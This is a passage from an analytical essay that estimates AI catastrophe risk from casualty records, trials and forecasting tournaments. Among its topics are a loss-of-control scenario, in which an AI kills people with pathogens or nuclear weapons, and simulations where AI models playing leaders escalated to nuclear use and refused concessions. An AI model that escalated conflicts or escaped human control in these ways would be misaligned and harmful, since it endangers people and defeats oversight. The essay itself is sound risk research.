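
A laboratory trial gives much less reason for alarm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models of mid-2025 without some of the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

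With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with AI generally got further through the tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies that also found no clear advantage over the internet, but those studies tested planning rather than laboratory work. The trial is better evidence of what a novice could do, at least with the models of mid-2025, which were much weaker than today's.

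In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 forecasters had tried to predict the trial's result. The forecasters' median guess was that 27% of the people with AI would succeed, about five times the real figure. So forecasters overestimated AI's usefulness in a laboratory, although they had underestimated its performance on a written test.

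The result only slightly lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate also covered outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their estimate would be 0.7%, only about twice the original 0.3%. That seems reasonable, since an attacker must also want to start an epidemic and have a virus that spreads.

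### More attacks or deadlier ones

More frequent attacks and deadlier pathogens both raise expected deaths, but they affect the worst case differently. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the two separately for attackers who work alone or in very small groups. No terrorist has yet started an epidemic, so he estimates the likely death toll from natural ones.

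| What AI can do | Chance of an epidemic per year | Deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added help | 0.15% | 2.5 million | 2,000 |
| Help with laboratory work and planning | 1.05% | 2.5 million | 14,000 |
| Also help to find new viruses | 1.3% | 10 million | 52,000 |

The values in the last column are lower than the product of the two columns before it, apparently because Righetti reports medians from a simulation. His 90% range for the 1.05% estimate runs from 0.15% to almost 13%.

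In the second row, AI multiplies λ by seven without changing the curve, so epidemics of every size become seven times as frequent. In the third row, a typical epidemic also kills four times as many people. With a survival exponent of 0.6, quadrupling every death toll makes epidemics above any given size 4^0.6, or about 2.3, times as frequent. On a pure power law, nobody could distinguish this increase from one caused by more attacks.

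The difference between more epidemics and deadlier ones appears if there is a limit on the death toll. If no natural epidemic could kill more than 300 million people, then even with seven times as many epidemics of the same kind, no single one would kill a tenth of humanity, but pathogens four times as deadly could. The difference also appears if AI flattens the curve instead of shifting it. If the exponent fell from 0.6 to 0.4, epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths would be no more common than before, but those with at least 10 million would be 2.5 times as common, and those with at least 800 million would be six times as common.

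If human-caused epidemics grow as natural ones have, the experts' forecasts can be extended to a loss of a tenth of humanity. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would have about a 0.46% chance of killing 800 million. The experts' baseline of 0.3% a year then implies such a loss about once in 73,000 years, and their forecast of 1.5% implies one about every 15,000 years. Righetti notes that forecasters, especially experts, consider human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths far less likely than the natural record implies. But an attacker who could design pathogens might get around immunity, which helped to end past epidemics. The records support multiplying λ much better than they support extending the curve.

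### Wars fought with AI

Weapons guided by AI would mostly kill people with explosives and bullets, as older weapons did, but they might let wars grow larger. Armies have always had to recruit and replace soldiers, and heavy losses can turn the public against a war. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, could weaken both limits. They could also make war records less useful, because two armies made up mostly of machines could kill a great many civilians without reaching the 1,000 combatant deaths required for the standard list of wars.

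There is little battlefield evidence on how autonomy affects death tolls. UN monitors counted 418 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine in the first half of 2026, up from 218 a year earlier, according to Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026). In The Star's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026), a UN official also attributes the rise in civilian casualties to ballistic missiles and glide bombs. Deaths from a cheap weapon can clearly rise fast within one war, but the drone counts can't be used to estimate how much autonomy adds because they don't separate drones that choose their own targets from those that people steer.

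There is more evidence on escalation, all of it from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. They never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a small one to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini 3 Flash started it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random accident in the simulation worsened an attack or threat it had already chosen.

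Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far more restraint in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model picked nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but picked a threat of nuclear use in 8% to 22%.

Part of this gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, would use them in about 26% of such games. GPT-5.2, which took part in both experiments, used nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline, which is quite consistent with that estimate, and in every game with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, but time pressure seems to matter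 a great deal.

Faster escalation affects the size of wars more than their number. In the growth model that Dickens considers plausible for battle deaths, it lowers the survival exponent. If AI doubled the pace of escalation without ending wars sooner, an exponent of 0.6 would fall to 0.3, and the chance that a war became ten times deadlier would rise from 25% to 50%. If AI also helped governments agree to ceasefires twice as fast, the exponent would stay at 0.6.

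The simulations are a reason to worry about the first possibility, but they don't measure what real governments would do. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI would then influence a war mainly by giving advice, and its advice isn't very consistent. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

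### Self-driving cars and similar products

Ordinary statistics work well for self-driving cars. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers on similar streets would have had 3.77, so its cars had 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. If crashes are independent, chance would rarely change a count of 180 by more than about 15%.

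A few hundred crashes are enough to estimate the average harm per crash, because no car crash is thousands of times worse than a typical one. A single war, however, can double the average for a whole century.

The comparison still rests on some assumptions. Waymo raises the human crash rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently checked the comparison using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

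Even these data are sparse for the most serious crashes. Waymo's rates imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. That is 95% fewer, but because the count is so small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

A flaw in the shared software could still cause many crashes on the same day, but the number of people in and around the cars would limit the toll. The same methods should work for delivery robots or AI that reads medical scans, as long as somebody records how much people use them.

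### Blackouts and financial crises

Good records of infrastructure failures exist, but most don't measure deaths. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman fitted a power law to American blackouts by the number of customers who lost power. Their density exponent was about 2.3, so a large blackout has about a 5% chance of being at least ten times larger. A forecaster could use that curve to estimate the size of blackouts caused by an AI that runs one local grid. The curve might not apply if the same AI ran many grids, because one error might reach all of them despite the separation that limited past blackouts.

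Estimating how many people such failures would kill adds far more uncertainty than estimating how often they happen. In 2024, forecasters from Samotsvety estimated the risk from solar storms, which can damage power grids. Most of their methods gave a 4% to 11% chance per decade of a storm like the one in 1859. But they thought the chance that such a storm would kill a million people could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Their final range was 0.00066% to 0.71% per decade. The top is about 1,000 times the bottom, and nearly all of that spread comes from the uncertainty about deaths.

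Financial crises are even harder to measure this way. Samotsvety estimated a 0.59% chance that one directly kills more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. One of its forecasters pointed out that life expectancy in the United States may have risen during the Great Depression, while the collapse of the Soviet Union led to an estimated 3 million extra deaths in Russia over ten years. That averages 300,000 a year, well below the one-million threshold.

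A financial crisis caused by AI trading systems could ruin millions of people but add little to death tolls. Lost income or jobs would be a better measure, and past crises provide data on both. Those data may understate the risk of extreme losses if many banks come to rely on the same few AI models, because the banks might all sell at once.

### Loss of control and gradual loss of influence

An AI beyond human control might kill people by familiar means, such as pathogens or nuclear weapons. But surrender, exhaustion and immunity, which limited past wars and epidemics, might not stop such an AI. The historical S(x) describes events that had those limits, so it might not apply. History also provides no estimate of the rate λ, because there are no past cases to count.

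Samotsvety's forecasts show how much harder the estimate becomes without a record. The question in each case was whether the cause would kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. For natural pandemics, the forecasters could start from four such events in a century, which implies about a 34% chance per decade, and their estimates ranged from 10% to 30%. For AI, they ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster's reasoning combined a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

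0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

None of these inputs comes from a casualty record. The question also covered misuse and wars fought with AI, so the 40% isn't an estimate of loss of control alone.

A gradual loss of human influence would cause harm in a way that historical casualty records don't cover. Companies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better, until people's wishes had little effect on what happened. This could happen without an attack, and it might have no beginning, end or death toll to record. Economic trends, such as the share of national income that goes to workers, are closer to what a forecaster would need, but extending a trend is a different task from estimating the probability of extreme events.

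People might still die in large numbers eventually, if institutions that no longer needed them stopped providing for them. Until then, death tolls could look normal or even fall, because the same AI might be making roads and hospitals safer.

The table applies the three questions to each harm. Entries marked "data" rest on counts or experiments, and those marked "argument" rest on reasoning about how the harm would work.

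| Harm | Nearest record | What transfers | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics started with AI's help | Natural epidemics (data) | Spread by infection and a heavy tail (argument) | The past rate of attacks, and immunity as a limit (argument) |
| Wars fought with AI | Battle deaths since 1816 (data) | The rate at which wars begin (argument) | The pace of escalation (data, from simulations only), and the need for soldiers as a limit (argument) |
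| Crashes of self-driving cars | Crashes per mile (data) | Crash rates and their margins of error (data) | Independence, if one flaw affects a whole fleet (argument) |
| Failures of power grids | Customers affected by blackouts (data) | The sizes of local failures (argument) | Separation between grids that share an AI (argument) |
| Financial crises | Lost income and jobs (data) | The scale of economic losses (argument) | A steady link between losses and deaths (data, from two cases) |
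| Loss of control | No past case | Some physical means of killing (argument) | The frequency, the curve and the limits (argument) |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Economic trends (data) | Nothing from casualty curves (argument) | The idea of separate events with death tolls (argument) |

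## What published forecasts assume about the worst AI outcomes

No casualty record covers a loss of control over AI, but forecasters have published probabilities for AI catastrophes. Some give both the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity and the chance that it kills everyone. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability they assign to extinction if such a catastrophe happens. That probability can be converted into a survival exponent, which can be compared with the exponent for wars.

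The best source for this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The two death tolls are a factor of ten apart, so

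survival exponent = −log₁₀(chance of extinction / chance of catastrophe)

The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a summary by Hadshar, the nuclear ones from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and those for pathogens from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe | Implied survival exponent |
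|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 0.75 |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% | 0.60 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 1.73 |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% | 1.16 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1.90 |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% | 0.48 |

Studies of wars typically find exponents of 0.5 to 0.6. If that pattern held all the way to extinction, 25% to 32% of wars that killed a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. The AI experts' forecasts imply a share of about 25% for AI catastrophes, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply only slightly less. Neither group's forecasts for nuclear war follow this pattern. With an exponent of 0.6, the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe would imply a 1% chance of extinction, about 14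 times what they gave. Both groups apparently expect the probability of higher death tolls from war to drop off more steeply near extinction, but expect a much smaller drop-off for AI.

A danger with a flatter tail can be less likely than another to cause a catastrophe but more likely to cause extinction. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction by AI was five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. If they had expected AI catastrophes to end in extinction as rarely as nuclear ones, their estimate for extinction by AI would have been about 0.04% instead of 0.38%.

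A writer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy likewise believes that outright extinction is much less likely than a lesser global catastrophe for every known risk, "with the possible exception of advanced artificial intelligence". Hadshar also cites a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom in which respondents gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100, and the same chance that it would cause extinction. Those equal chances imply an exponent of zero, the all-or-nothing pattern that Dickens expects.

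### Whether anyone had a curve in mind

The close match between the AI experts and the war data is probably a coincidence. If forecasters had applied one fixed curve to AI, the share of catastrophes that end in extinction would be about the same for every date. But the superforecasters' share rises from 1% by 2030 to 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100, so the implied exponent falls from 2 to 0.75. The experts' share rises from 6% to 25%. A plausible explanation is that people expect later AI systems to be more capable of turning a catastrophe into extinction, but that is a belief about technology and isn't based on the statistics of past disasters.

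Dividing one median forecast by another can also mislead. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 12%, and the probability of extinction at 0.9%, 0.01% and 0.3%, respectively. The median extinction forecast (0.3%) is 15% of the median catastrophe forecast (2%). But dividing each forecaster's extinction probability by their own catastrophe probability gives 90%, 0.5% and 2.5%, and the median of those is 2.5%.

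The result also depends on which superforecasters are included. The tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's long-range forecasts, since nobody could check those forecasts against events. Among the 16 superforecasters who did this best, the median forecast was 1.82% for AI catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction. The extinction figure is about 5% of the catastrophe figure, which implies an exponent of 1.3, more than twice the usual value for wars.

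The tournament also asked about an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, which adds a third point to the curve for pathogens. The superforecasters gave 4% for that, 0.8% for a catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. The first tenfold increase in deaths divides their probability by 5 and the second by 80, so their curve falls much more steeply beyond a tenth of humanity. The biorisk experts gave 10.25%, 3% and 1%, dividing by about three each time, which is nearly a straight power law with an exponent of 0.5. Only seven biorisk experts answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, which the institute asked in a separate survey. There are no written rationales for those answers, because the institute worried that discussing them might give somebody dangerous ideas.

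### Base rates in the rationales

Participants relied on history most when forecasting natural epidemics. Williams reports that teams most often estimated that epidemics killing over 1% of humanity had occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, and several teams noted that this implies a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. Most participants adjusted the rate downwards, usually because medicine has improved. The median forecast was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts.

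For nuclear weapons, forecasters disagreed about which historical rate to start from. The most common answer was zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One use in 77 years implies about a 64% chance of another by 2100, so anyone who started from that rate and put the risk of catastrophe at 4% must have thought such a use had only about a 6% chance of becoming a catastrophe. That 6% depends largely on nuclear winter and can't come from the historical record. The institute suspects this is also why superforecasters and experts differed more over extinction than over catastrophe.

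In the arguments Hadshar quotes from the AI rationales about how AI could kill so many people, only team 341 mentions a base rate. Some of its members thought AI was very unlikely to kill nearly everyone "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but the quoted passage doesn't include the rate.

Most of the other arguments were about whether an AI could kill everyone and whether it would have a reason to. Team 344 pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Team 343 thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate raccoons. Some members of team 338 countered that an AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet.

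Sceptics did use history in another way. Several teams noted that earlier forecasts had predicted human-level AI too soon, so they were suspicious of new ones. Their reference class was past forecasts rather than past disasters, and it can lower an estimate of the risk only by making advanced AI seem further away.

### A million deaths in a year

In 2024, seven Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance that each of 16 causes would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. They used a model where they thought they had a good one. For the other causes, they took the geometric mean of their individual odds. The table leaves out three exotic causes, such as an alien invasion.

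| Cause | Chance | Range | Method | What the forecasters drew on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18–40% | Judgement | Two world wars in a century, and death rates since 1400 |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% | Judgement | Four pandemics in 100 years |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15–30% | Judgement | Little data |
| Third world war | 12% | 5–40% | Judgement | Mostly the chance of a war over Taiwan |
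| AI | 10% | 1–40% | Judgement | Other forecasts, and the chance of superintelligence |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% | Judgement | Projections of extra deaths |
| Biological or chemical accident | 2.4% | 0.8–10% | Judgement | Little data |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% | Judgement | A siege in 1346 that may have spread the Black Death |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2–2% | Model | Frequency of large eruptions |
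| American civil war | 0.92% | 0.05–3% | Judgement | One such war in about 300 years |
| Financial crisis | 0.59% | 0.2–2% | Judgement | Deaths after past crises |
| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066–0.71% | Model | Storms since 1859 |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | None given | Model | Frequency of impacts |

The models also rely on judgement. For volcanoes, one method counted past eruptions that would kill a million people today and gave a 1.5% to 5% chance per decade. Another used how often eruptions of a given size happen and how likely they are to devastate a city, and gave 0.09% to 0.48%. The forecasters preferred the second method but raised its range to 0.2–2%, which they described as a judgement call.

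The forecasters adjusted historical frequencies to estimate the risks from war and pandemics. They had no such starting point for AI and disagreed much more about it, and one reported estimates that ranged from 0.2% to 20%. Forecasters can sometimes agree without a shared record, as three did closely about biological weapons despite having almost no evidence. Because the six AI forecasts differ so much, their average depends on the method used, and the ordinary mean is 17% rather than 10%.

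None of the forecasters extends a curve of past death tolls in their comments about AI. If they had used one with an exponent of 0.6, their 10% chance of a million deaths would imply about a 0.05% chance per decade that AI kills everyone.

### Near-extinction once a catastrophe has begun

Metaculus asks forecasters directly how likely a catastrophe is to reduce the population by at least 95%, while the tournament's equivalent has to be calculated from its medians. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) defines a catastrophe as a loss of at least 10% of the population. A late-2025 copy of one question in the series gives a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, reaches the 95% threshold. The equivalent forecasts are 5% in the nuclear question (2018) and 7% in the biological question. These forecasts imply survival exponents of about 0.53 for AI, 1.33 for nuclear war and 1.18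 for biology.

This is the same pattern as in the tournament, and here it can't be the result of dividing medians from two separate questions. Metaculus forecasters estimate a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happens, will be caused by AI. If catastrophes with other causes end in near-extinction about as often as nuclear and biological ones do, AI would account for roughly 60% of near-extinctions.

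There is some evidence that forecasters on the site don't simply extend historical curves. The biological question in *Ragnarök Question Series* (Besiroglu, 2019) includes Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation from past attacks. Its exponent of 0.5 would put the chance of near-extinction after a catastrophe at 32%, but the forecasters put it at 7%. (In a summary of the question, their annual chance of extinction from such attacks is misreported as the chance of an attack, which makes attacks look ten times too rare.)

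A 95% loss would still leave 400 million people alive. On a newer Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), the forecast is 2%. That is between the forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts, but only 76 people had answered. They also had little incentive to be accurate, because no one would lose points for forecasting 0% if humanity died out.

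### Percentages and odds

Estimates of AI extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1-in-X" and gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

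titotal explains this by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. Odds make people think of lotteries, while percentages make them think of everyday chances between 1% and 100%, so either version could be the misleading one. The institute also changed two things at once, the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from each.

The ratios between risks changed much less than the estimates themselves. The median estimate of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, while the AI estimate fell by a similar factor, going from two fifths of the total to half. If comparisons between severities are equally robust, the implied exponents may be more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate them.

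But percentages could also make a tail look flatter than people believe it is. The public's median estimates for extinction by nuclear weapons were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, which suggests that many people would not go below 1%. Their median for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 10%, so the implied exponent is 0.7, much lower than the superforecasters' or the nuclear experts'. Anyone reluctant to write a number like 0.01% will give extinction a probability too close to that of catastrophe. Superforecasters were willing to write such numbers, since their median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.0001%. The AI experts may have been less willing, which could partly explain the low exponent implied by their estimates of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

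### What has changed since the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

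This counts against the superforecasters' views on timing, but it can't explain most of the gap between their estimates of AI risk and the highest ones. Seventy-eight of them also answered a survey after the tournament. Their median forecast in the tournament had been a 0.225% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. When asked in the survey to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%. Correcting their timelines might therefore raise their estimate four- or fivefold, which would still leave it low, and the rest of the disagreement is about what such an AI would do.

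Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. This modestly supports using historical rates. But the institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. Predicting no change would likewise be correct about extinction in every year before it occurred.

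The institute also announced a panel of experts who will repeatedly forecast AI progress. Such forecasts extend trends in AI capability rather than casualty records, so they could improve estimates of when dangerous systems will arrive but not of how many people those systems would kill.

The highest recent estimates don't use historical rates. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His reason, according to Fortune (2026), is that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* adds that he considers the risk from current models low and worries about future systems that could improve themselves.

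So Hubinger gives extinction within a decade at least as high a probability as Samotsvety gave to AI killing a million people in a year. He is reasoning about how AI might work, as Steinhardt mostly was when he added 10 percentage points for AI, and a long record without extinctions would be barely relevant to that argument. The argument also doesn't show where Hubinger's number came from. The lack of a plan is a good reason to worry, but it would fit 3% or 40% about as well as 10%.

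Hubinger's estimate doesn't show how likely he thinks smaller catastrophes are, either. If a quarter of AI catastrophes end in extinction, as the median forecasts of the tournament's AI experts imply, a 10% chance of extinction means a 40% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity within the decade. On Dickens's all-or-nothing view, the chance of losing a tenth would be barely above 10%. Paul Christiano, who gave no probability, warned the same week that "most people could die", Semafor reports. That would mean billions of deaths but some survivors, an outcome that Dickens considers unlikely.
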